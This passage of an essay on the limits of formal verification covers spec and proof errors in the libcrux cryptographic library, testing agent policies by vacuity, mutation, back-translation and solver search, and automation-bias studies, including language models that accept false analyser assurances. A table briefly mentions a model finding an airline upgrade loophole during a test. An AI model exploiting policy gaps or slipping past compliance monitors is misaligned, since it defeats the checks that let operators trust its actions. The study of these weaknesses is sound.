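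Two others were safety checks that could never trigger. Hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and compared it with a limit far larger than any 32-bit number. Symbolic Software, the firm where Kobeissi works, reports in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) that the counter would silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse old values, the same kind of reuse that broke WPA2. The other check was in code that verifies signatures under ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, and was meant to reject certain numbers above a limit. In one version of the standard, the numbers can reach 131,072 and the limit is 130,994, but a doubled constant had raised the limit to 262,066, so a log of this check would have contained only passes. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) dates that mistake to January 2025.

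#### Four errors inside them

The remaining four errors were in the files that are supposed to define and prove correctness, written in the proof language F*. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three of them, all in ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys.

ML-KEM shrinks numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, so the formula should be:

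expand(x) = ⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That number is correct in the neighbouring formula for shrinking, which divides by 3,329, and somebody evidently copied it from there. With *d* = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software says that the faulty formula disagrees with the standard on every input. This is true for four of the five values of *d* it lists. At the other, *d* = 11, the formula is still plainly wrong, but it differs from the standard on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs and expands 0 to 0.

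The next error was in the description of encryption. ML-KEM does some of its arithmetic in a transformed representation, much as a sound can be stored as frequencies. The specification added transformed numbers to ordinary ones without converting them back first. The description of decryption, thirty lines further down, included this conversion.

A third error was a false lemma in a proof. It stated that a function returning 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always returns numbers that fit in one bit. The project's status page listed that module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file said the tools had checked it only loosely. The default build settings made the proof tool accept the slow modules, including this one, without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned the checking on.

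In the fourth error, which concerned ML-DSA, a definition multiplied *x* by *x* instead of by *y*. The proof tool couldn't detect the error because the developers had hidden the definition from it and supplied a list of unproved facts about multiplication instead. Those facts described ordinary multiplication, which is also what the processor does, so proofs that used only those facts may have reached true conclusions. Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on this definition is worthless therefore seems too strong. But nobody had checked the facts against the definition, and the two contradicted each other.

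None of the four errors made the running code wrong. In the two faulty ML-KEM formulas, the code was right and the specification was wrong. Because they computed different things, no sound proof could have shown that they agree. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken when it writes that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Anyone who had tried to finish the proof would have got stuck and looked for the reason, but the build skipped that step, so the errors survived.

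This safeguard works only when the code and the specification come from separate sources. The libcrux programmers followed the public standard correctly in their code, so comparing the code with the specification could have exposed the mistake. If a language model writes a checker from a formal rule, as in interwhen, the checker will match the rule even if the rule is wrong.

#### The developer's reply

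Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first batch of findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He warns readers not to expect verified libraries to be free of bugs. He describes HACL*, an older library he worked on, which has 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the small unverified pieces around the verified code. Libcrux, he writes, is a young pre-release library, and each part documents what its developers have proved. He admits that he introduced the faulty fallback. He also writes, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

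Symbolic Software responded by citing the three ML-KEM errors and attributed the two faulty formulas to a file Bhargavan wrote in August 2024. It also complained that his post left out four of the six bugs then public and never mentioned hpke-rs, which had the most dangerous bugs.

Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means only the code that runs, since all four errors were in definitions and proofs. But one module listed on the status page as having a correctness proof had a proof that relied on a false lemma. He also writes that all the code must pass verification before any change is merged, which is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip the slow modules.

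The dispute over conduct is harder to judge. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs' Approach to TLS* (2026) says that the company closed four proposed fixes, blocked Symbolic Software's account, called its disclosures irresponsible and then applied the fixes without credit. The record on credit is mixed. A security advisory that GCVE reproduces names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs, and Symbolic Software itself notes that two later fixes credit the discoverer. Symbolic Software has a commercial interest, because it sells security services and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. The code is public, so readers can check the technical findings whatever anyone's motives.

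The same post reports five bugs beyond the thirteen. The most striking is in Bertie, an implementation of TLS (the protocol behind secure websites) that had been the subject of verification research. Bertie checks that a server holds the key for the certificate it presents, but not who issued the certificate or which site it names. Anyone could therefore make their own certificate and impersonate a bank. Bhargavan's post does say that the company's projects differ in how ready they are for use.

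Other teams show more clearly what their proofs cover. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but its developers documented the limits and ran the proofs automatically. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, a 2026 report on Microsoft's SymCrypt library, describes how the programmers put a "verify" label in the source code to mark where the proofs apply.

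### Did the proofs delay the search?

| Case | How long the fault lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw landing logic | About 5 years of airline service | Investigators, after the crash |
| Wi-Fi handshake | About 13 years, 12 of them after the proof | A researcher reading code |
| Airline cabin upgrade | Over a year in public | The model, during a test |
| Needham–Schroeder | 17 years, about 6 of them after the proof | Lowe, with an automatic search |
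| Verified distributed systems | Up to about 2 years | Fonseca and colleagues, by review and testing |
| Four libcrux specification and proof errors | 9 to 18 months | Kobeissi, by reading the source |

A flaw's long survival doesn't show that a proof discouraged people from looking for it. The Needham–Schroeder flaw had lasted about eleven years before anyone published the proof, so the proof can't explain most of the delay, and the Warsaw rule had no proof.

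The Wi-Fi case comes closest to direct testimony for the replacement hypothesis. Vanhoef has said he found the flaw while putting off work on another paper. He was rereading code he knew well, came to the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He and Piessens suggested that formal proofs may even be counterproductive, because people can lose interest in auditing implementations once a protocol has a proof. This is still a suspicion, as nobody has counted how many people audited Wi-Fi code before and after 2005.

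Libcrux is relevant to the freed-attention hypothesis because Bhargavan says a benefit of verification is that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the unverified parts. Nine of the thirteen bugs were in those parts, including a missing check that the relevant standard requires in capital letters. Either testers and reviewers didn't shift their attention there or they didn't shift enough of it. We can't tell whether the proofs made things worse without a similar unverified library for comparison. The false lemma is more informative, because the status page gave readers a reason to skip that module and the build system skipped it too.

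In all of these cases, people found the fault by reading code, testing it, searching with different assumptions or investigating a wreck, not by rechecking the finished proof.

### Two old arguments about proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis anticipated some of this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, because this process tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody does this with them, and a computer's output of "verified" is a poor substitute. They also doubted that specifications would be much simpler than programs, and pointed out that the step from an informal wish to a formal specification can never itself be formal.

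They also warned about scrutiny, describing what they called the Titanic effect. People who feel that a structure is provably right start removing its safety margins, so when it fails, it fails badly.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, dismissed the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Modern proof checkers provided a better reply. They spare people the dull work of reading the proofs, and many people scrutinise the checkers themselves because thousands of proofs depend on them. This largely answers the worry about wrong steps, provided that somebody runs the checker, but not the worry about specifications.

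Needham–Schroeder is a difficult case for the 1979 argument, though. The proof was short, its authors were eminent and their paper was widely read. It got about as much social checking as a proof about software can get, yet the flaw went unnoticed for about six years. Readers who share an assumption with the authors are unlikely to question it. Lowe instead modelled an intruder who had an account on the network and used a machine to search for attacks.

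The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object. A running program is a physical process, so any conclusion about what it will do needs premises about the hardware and its surroundings, and only observation can support those.

Ten computer scientists sent the journal an angry letter. The main reply was that Fetzer had refuted something nobody believed, since every engineer calculates with models, and a bridge designer doesn't give up mathematics just because steel can rust. John Dobson and Brian Randell were less comfortable. Their *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989) argued that specialists knew the limits in private, while the public had come to believe verification could do more. The libcrux dispute is similar. Bhargavan lists the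 compilers, libraries and tools that users must still trust, and Symbolic Software objects to advertising that promised "the highest level of assurance".

Fetzer's argument suggests treating a proof's assumptions as claims about the world that somebody can test, but it gives no reason to abandon proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how the SymCrypt team tests its models of processor instructions by comparing their results with those of the real instructions on actual hardware. Libcrux's faulty definition of multiplication lasted nine months. A comparison on inputs as simple as 2 and 3 would have exposed the error, since the definition would have returned 4 and the chip 6.

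## Testing the policy before relying on the proof

The libcrux developers could have checked their definition of multiplication against a chip, but nobody can check a refund policy that way. Compliance proofs usually take the policy as given. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives formal guarantees for a monitor that checks agents' actions, but assumes that the policy faithfully represents what its user intends. Somebody therefore has to test the policy separately, and it makes sense to start with the checks a machine can do alone.

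### Rules that never apply

A formal rule can pass because nothing ever triggers it, as the refund formula does on a trace without refunds. Specialists call this vacuity and test for it mechanically by replacing part of the rule with something else, even "false", and checking again. If the rule passes whatever they put there, that part has no effect on the result.

Suppose the shop adds a second rule that any refund over $500 needs a manager's approval. If we replace "a manager approved it" with "false", the new rule forbids every refund over $500. It still passes on every compliant trace because the original $500 limit already forbids those refunds, so a manager's approval can never make a difference. The manager probably wanted approval to allow larger refunds, but the original limit forbids them even with approval.

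The reviewer can discover this before any agent exists by comparing the rules with each other. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops this idea for specifications that have no system yet. It builds on earlier work on removing rules that the others already imply.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They wrote that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The figure is old and comes from one company's chips, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate in agents' policies.

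The closest figures for agents cover a wider class of broken rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate on tool calls, then checked each rule against the descriptions of the tools. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. Some of these rules read arguments that their tools don't take. Others applied far too often. One required customers to authenticate before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate them, so no conversation could have got past it. A much larger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidate rules still read arguments that didn't exist.

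Experienced engineers also look by eye for conditions that a proof doesn't use. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 people who had worked on large projects in Dafny. One described a colleague's discount function, which required a percentage of at most 100 but guaranteed only that the result would not be negative. That guarantee would also hold at 150%, so the proof didn't need the limit. To a reviewer, an unused condition like this suggests that the guarantee is too weak.

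### Changing the rules on purpose

Mutation testing means introducing a small error into a rule and running the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests can't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. Richard De Millo helped invent the method for ordinary programs shortly before he criticized program proofs in 1979.

Say the shop has three tests for its refund rule. The agent should refund a $200 order that is 10 days old, but not a $600 order that is 10 days old or a $200 order that is 90 days old.

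| Change to the rule | Does any test fail? |
|---|---|
| Remove the age limit | Yes, the 90-day-old order |
| Raise $500 to $5,000 | Yes, the $600 order |
| Raise 30 days to 60 | No |
| Change "under 30 days" to "30 days or under" | No |
| Change "up to $500" to "under $500" | No |

Two more tests deal with all three survivors. One uses an order exactly 30 days old, which the agent should refuse to refund, and the other uses an order for exactly $500, which it should refund. To write them, somebody also has to look up or decide what happens on day 30.

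None of these changes reveals the missing limit per customer, because the method only alters existing rules. A reviewer can partly make up for this by adding a rule. If the reviewer adds "no customer may have more than one refund", all five tests still pass. Evidently none of them involves a customer who comes back for a second refund, and that is useful to know even if the extra rule is a bad one.

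A related method changes the program instead of the rules and counts how many broken versions the specification rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. A verifier accepted a language model's incomplete specification of the function, but it also accepted an empty specification, which demands nothing. The mutation scores were 0.36 for the model's specification, 0.09 for the empty one and 0.94 for an exact one. These scores rank the three correctly but don't show what to repair. The empty specification should have scored zero, and its 0.09 came from a check that the verifier could not prove in one altered program.

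Mutation is far from universal practice. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites interviews with 30 practitioners, of whom 7 used it to check that a property meant something and 8 looked at examples instead. (Planting errors can also test the reviewers themselves, which is a different exercise.)

### Scenarios, and who writes them

Coverage is the share of rules that the scenarios exercise. The shop's five tests exercise both the age limit and the amount limit, so coverage is complete, but the shop would still lose $19,600 to the forty refunds. Coverage counts only existing rules, so a missing rule can't lower it. Going through the written policy clause by clause, as He and colleagues do, doesn't help either if the written policy also lacks the rule.

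Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, wrote rules about which tools an agent may use and in what combinations. The rules decided all 20 of their scenarios correctly. Twelve scenarios involved a single tool call, and eight involved several steps, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. A version of the policy without the combination rules still decided all twelve single-call scenarios correctly, but it allowed four multi-step workflows that should have been blocked. Testing only single calls would have missed this problem.

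Ravindran and Deochake interpret their perfect score cautiously. They designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the score shows that the software implements the rules, but not how well the rules cover real use. Their policy always gives the same answer to the same facts, but they warn readers to treat this "not as a proof that the policy is complete". A wrong rule or a missing exception would produce the same wrong answer every time. For future policies, they recommend coverage and mutation tests, scenarios by independent authors, and formal statements of the most important safety properties.

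For the shop, an independent author could be someone from the returns desk who has seen neither the written policy nor the formula. The manager explains only the aim, which is to give honest customers their money back quickly without inviting fraud, and asks for twenty short stories with the right outcome for each. The author will probably think of the customer who sends everything back, and that story exposes the missing limit. They may also remember parcels that arrived five weeks late. The formal rule refuses those refunds because it counts from the order date.

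Recorded conversations are another source of scenarios, and nobody wrote them to fit the rules. Yu and colleagues test new rules on transcripts of an agent that worked without a gate. During development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed the task correctly. An engineer interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues ran verified code alongside the live system for months. Even after extensive random testing, the engineer still found seven or eight differences on real traffic.

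### Translating the rules back into English

The manager can't read the formula but can read a description of it. In back-translation, somebody translates the logic back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original request. This method works best if the translator hasn't seen the request before translating.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, built a tool that enforces this. One language model describes a formal specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares that description with the requirement. In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the first item of a list. The specification has one wrong index, so the first model writes that the result contains everything except the last item, which obviously disagrees with the requirement. When the team let the first model read the requirement, the share of faulty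 specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the model described what it expected to find.

The blind method's average accuracy on faithful and faulty specifications was 8 to 10 points higher than a single model's when shown both texts. Part of this gain came from hints in the prompt, and most of it may disappear as models improve. With the strongest judge tested, a variant of the method did about as well as a single call with the same hints. Verification could not replace either approach, because all 182 faulty Dafny specifications in the benchmark passed it.

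The shop's formula, translated back into English, reads "Each refund must be for an order under 30 days old and must not exceed $500." A manager who meant $500 per customer could notice the mistake from the word "each." But if the manager never thought about repeat claims, the check will pass because the sentence matches the written policy.

#### How often translations go wrong

Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. By November, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) had reported a lower error rate on a narrower task, translating 714 sentences from requirements documents into rules about who may access what. Every output was well formed, and the team judged 95.7% of them faithful to the original sentence, without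 knowing which system had produced each one.

That leaves 31 sentences with errors. In most of these, the system recorded a permission or duty as a fact about what belongs to what. Back-translation and a few fixed checks flagged 75 sentences for a person to reread, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Three of the five missed sentences had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording.

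In a test with 120 deliberately over-broad rules, such as access to a whole patient record where the sentence mentioned only an identifier, back-translation caught 90.8%, while structural checks, which examine only form, caught 9.2%. Enforcement tests don't help find such errors either. An access-control engine from the US standards institute NIST gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but the team had worked out those answers from the compiled rules, errors included. The engine also can't evaluate conditions, so in a plain export, 98 of the 715 permissions would have applied at all times even though the text allowed them only sometimes.

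Other studies find the same kinds of error at different rates, partly because their tasks and models differ:

- In *LogicSkills* (2026), just over half of 1,803 wrong translations into logic were well formed and meant something else.
- Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark of verified programs whose makers read their specifications by hand. They judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated.
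- *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a manual audit of a 48-item checklist that GPT-5.4 wrote from an airline's policy. The checklist left out half of a rule about refunds for downgrades, and two of its items had no basis in the policy. Most of its errors would have caused extra blocking.

Asking a model whether a translation is right is the easiest check, but it can be almost useless. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), two small models accepted more than 96% of correct translations on a hard test set but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the wrong ones. Stricter methods that translated formulas into English and back, then compared the results with the originals, rejected almost everything.

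### Searching for a compliant disaster

A reviewer can search a policy for a bad ending, much as Lowe searched Needham–Schroeder for an attack. One tool for this is a solver, the kind of program Dafny relies on for its proofs. A solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them, and it can sometimes prove that none exist.

The reviewer first has to define a bad ending. For the shop, it could be a loss of more than $5,000, where the loss is the money refunded minus the price of the goods that came back. The query is then:

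find a trace in which
for every refund call *c*: age(*c*) < 30 days and amount(*c*) ≤ $500
and (total refunded) − (price of goods returned) > $5,000

Ten refunds of at most $500 can't lose more than $5,000, so losing more than that takes at least eleven. Eleven refunds of $490 lose $5,390 if the goods are never returned, and the formal policy doesn't require their return. No rule stops the agent from refunding the same order eleven times, so the fraudster didn't need forty orders.

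The reviewer can now add rules one at a time and repeat the search. The answers are simple enough to check by hand:

| Rules in force | A compliant trace that loses $5,390 |
|---|---|
| The original rule | One order, refunded eleven times at $490 |
| Also: one refund per order | One customer with eleven orders |
| Also: at most $1,000 per customer in any 30 days | Six accounts, five with two refunds each and one with a single refund |
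| Also: refund only after the goods are back, and never more than the customer paid for them | None |

The limit per customer helps, but opening six accounts isn't hard, and a fraudster can also claim two refunds every 30 days from a single account for about five months.

In the model, the last set of rules stops the loss completely. Each refund is no larger than the price of the goods that came back, and each order counts only once, so total refunds can't exceed the value returned. In reality, the database records only that a parcel came back, so a customer could send back a brick and still get a refund. The rule also makes honest customers wait for their money, which may be what the manager bought the agent to avoid. A solver can't determine whether preventing the loss is worth that delay. The manager might reasonably accept the risk of six accounts and ask someone to watch for them.

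It also helps to search for harmless traces that the rules block. For example, the $1,000 limit stops a customer from returning three $400 coats.

A solver also searches only what its model describes. If the model has no tool for issuing store credit, no answer will involve store credit, just as the proof about Wi-Fi could not cover a key installation that its model left out.

### Does every check need another specification?

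People had to choose the $5,000, define what counts as a loss, decide the right outcome of each test, and write the request that the back-translation is compared with. Each of these is a small specification that could be wrong. A sceptic can therefore object that checking a specification requires another specification, which also needs checking, and so on without end.

Checking a policy only requires a second statement of what it should do, with errors in different places. The objection isn't fatal, because each check doesn't need a higher authority than the last. Suppose the written policy misses one important case in ten, and so does a set of scenarios by someone else. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same case about once in a hundred. When the two disagree, people have a specific question to settle, and they can usually answer it without working out every rule for refunds.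 A manager who never thought of a limit per customer can still easily see that eleven refunds for one order is wrong.

The airline benchmark provides a real example, because it contains both a written policy and a list of expected outcomes. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits found contradictions between the two. The policy gives insured customers a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but one expected outcome has the agent cancel insured flights for other reasons. The auditors didn't need to know in advance which version was right to find these contradictions.

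The one-in-a-hundred figure holds only if the misses are unrelated, and the engineers interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues knew how easily that assumption fails. One warned that a specification that closely resembles the program is just as likely to contain a bug. Two others first write their requirements in plain English, without any code, because even rough code starts to shape their idea of the solution.

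A second language model is a less independent check than one might hope. Habib and colleagues repeated their check with a judge model from a different company. On its own, the second judge did nearly as well as the first, finding 24 of the 31 errors. But it found only one of the five errors the first judge had missed. The numbers are small, and both runs shared the same fixed checks, but the remaining errors seem hard for both models.

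The risk is greatest when the same person or model writes everything. A shop could ask one model for the policy, the formula, the test scenarios and the back-translation, and all four might agree perfectly because they all omit repeat claims. More documents from the same source would make the agreement look more impressive without revealing the omission.

At some point, testing against the real world is better than consulting another document. In an audit of a restaurant's payment system, the code and the emulator of the payment company were based on the same misunderstanding of the company's responses, so no number of tests against the emulator could reveal the mistake. The auditors' tests missed it, but a single request to the payment company's own test service revealed it.

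## What experiments show about people who check behind automation

These tests take time, and a manager who already has a proof that the agent complied may decide to skip them. Psychologists have studied a similar choice since the 1990s, often with pilots or flight simulators. They examined how carefully people check something when a machine already checks it for them.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's wrong advice despite contradicting information in front of them. A clerk at the shop makes an omission error if they see refund after refund go to the same customer and do nothing because no alert has appeared. The clerk makes a commission error if the monitor mistakenly blocks an honest customer's refund and they uphold the block with a valid receipt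 on the desk. A compliance proof gives no advice about the policy, so omission errors are the bigger worry here.

### Eighty students in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment from her work with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

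Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and only one student followed none, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the directions were wrong.

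The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. A manager who looked only at the totals would keep the aid and not notice that one kind of error had become more than ten times as common. A compliance proof could similarly reduce a shop's total number of losses while increasing the number caused by bad rules.

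The experiment was also, in effect, a small test of the freed-attention hypothesis. The aid took over most of the watching, so students who had it should have had more attention left for the joystick. But their tracking was not significantly better, and they found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. A study of this size could have missed a modest improvement, and following a target with a joystick is very unlike reading a policy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will put the effort they save into the next most useful task.

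In a questionnaire after the flights, the students reported how much they felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who felt this more strongly had made more errors of both kinds. This is some evidence that blame and scrutiny are connected, since people who feel less responsible may also check less carefully. But because the students answered after flying, those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

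In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as individuals. These omissions are the errors that matter most for compliance proofs, and they were no less common when the experimenters told students that they must verify the aid's directions, put the word "Verify" on the screen, or explained omission and commission errors in advance. The explanation did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with normal training to 2.59.

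### Why people stop looking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both kinds of error come from how people allocate attention. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all closely, so they look most often where they expect trouble. A reliable aid makes its part of the job look safe, so they check it less and attend more to the tasks they still do by hand. If nothing goes wrong, they check it even less. Some people look at the right gauge but fail to take in what it shows.

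Much of this is sensible, since an aid is of little use if people redo all of its work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

On their account, the first step in the shop is harmless. The proof covers the agent's calls, so the manager stops reading them. The attention this frees can go to the policy, but it can also go to a late supplier, the staff rota and a hundred emails. The manager soon hears about it if those are neglected, but gets no sign of a missing limit on refunds per customer for weeks, until somebody adds up the month's losses. If the account is right, a reviewer with nothing to do except read the policy should be fairly safe from missing such a flaw, but a busy one should not.

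### Checking an AI's answers

More recent experiments use AI systems in place of cockpit aids. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest, *Bias in the Loop*, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. The rules for what counted as a correct figure stayed on the screen throughout.

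People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules.

That seems worrying for policy review, where nearly every error is of the last kind, but the scored tables contained only four wrong figures, so the 31% may largely reflect one hard table. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but people could recognise this only if they understood a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. Only 21% got it right. The rest rejected the figure, which people who trusted the AI too much would have accepted. People seem to have struggled with these tables because they didn't understand the rules, and a shop can't fix that by telling its reviewers to be more suspicious. The experiment also had no group that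 worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught on their own.

The experiment does show that participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures when rejecting one took extra work. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A policy reviewer's objections can cause far more work than typing a number. If somebody has to rewrite the formula, regenerate the checker and prove it again every time a reviewer finds a missing rule, the reviewer has a reason to decide that the rule isn't missing.

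People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. People treated the AI's later answers the same way whether its first three were all right or all wrong, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a good record makes people less careful. However, three answers are a very short record compared with months of dashboards showing no problems.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who know that a system is usually right but can't easily tell when it is wrong. The 192 participants each got four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned an OpenAI model (now a very old one) and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each person's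 four questions correctly when the researchers put them to it directly.

People working alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

Their questioning helped some of them. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model's replies had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or had pieced the answer together from several exchanges. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

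In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. After this research they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The same could happen to a reviewer who spends the hours saved by a compliance proof on studying the proof itself. Each theorem they followed would make them more confident in the agent, but they would spend none of that time checking the refund limit.

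### Do professionals do better?

Students and paid volunteers have little reason to care about the result, so people who check work as part of their job may be more careful. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who saw a student's work with a suggested score and then gave their own grade. Some teachers believed that an AI had suggested the score, and others that a human colleague had.

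When the score was unfairly harsh, teachers were less likely to correct it if they believed it came from the AI. According to PsyPost, their final grades were on average 22% further from the correct grade than when the same score came from a colleague. This comparison is better than most because any suggested number tends to pull people towards it, and both groups saw the same number. The 22% is a relative figure, so it could amount to a small part of a grade. The finding also concerns commission errors, and a proof about an agent's calls doesn't suggest a verdict on the policy the way a score suggests a grade.

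The best case against worrying about automation bias comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of studies in which people analysed data with an AI's help. Nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work.

Most of the studies that did find it had used people with no stake in the outcome. Five recruited crowd workers for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Two tested people with relevant expertise on a task that wasn't part of their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. (The three groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the count is a little off.)

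Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This is plausible, and it is a reason for caution in applying the 2.44 missed events to a professional reviewer. But it isn't settled, because the experts in these studies differed from the crowd workers in knowledge, motivation and type of task, and nobody can say which difference mattered. Money made no clear difference when Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, or when Recchia and colleagues offered one for good questioning, although a bonus of 75 pence is a much weaker incentive than a job. The AI label also affected teachers, even though grading is part of their job.

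The effect is probably smaller among experts doing their own work than among students in a simulator, but there is no good estimate of how much smaller. It is also unclear which group the shop's manager is closer to. The manager is an expert on refunds and has a stake in them, like the clinicians in the reassuring studies, but may know no more than a crowd worker about what a Lean proof covers.

### When the reviewer is a language model

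Many companies will ask another AI to review their agent's policy, and language models have a version of the same weakness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models that look for security holes in C and C++ code with the help of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. The models had to decide whether each function was vulnerable or safe.

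The analyser's notes described which safety checks protected each risky operation and which seemed to be missing. Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes, writing that the missing check was present in some vulnerable functions (a false assurance) and that a check was missing from some repaired functions that had it (a false alarm). A model could disprove either claim by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms were meant to lower its accuracy on repaired functions but raised it from 67% to 79%, because they led the model to look for the check and find it.

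The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it often repeated as fact. It had mostly failed to check the assurances, since it refuted 76% of the false ones, and 79% of the false alarms, when the researchers asked it to check every claim in a separate step.

Liu and Gao then tried seven more models. In four of them, false assurances reduced vulnerability detection by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the seven. On a fresh sample, deepseek-chat's drop in detection shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. One of the seven called nearly everything vulnerable, so neither kind of note affected its answers. All of the models came from four Chinese companies, and most ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models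 may behave differently.

A compliance proof is an assurance, and these models tended not to check assurances. But the proof is true, and true notes in the main study changed accuracy by about 2 points, within the margin of error.

An early pilot with 30 pairs is more worrying. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without any notes and 11 with the analyser's notes. With the same notes presented as a checklist to work through, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly. Once it had dealt with every item, it was more inclined to call the function safe. It treated the list as the whole job, as the replacement hypothesis predicts a reviewer would treat a proof, and no false statement had misled it. A pilot of this size can't establish much, but of these experiments it comes closest to the case of the forty refunds, where every check was correct and the fault was in something none of them covered.

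### When the aid is right

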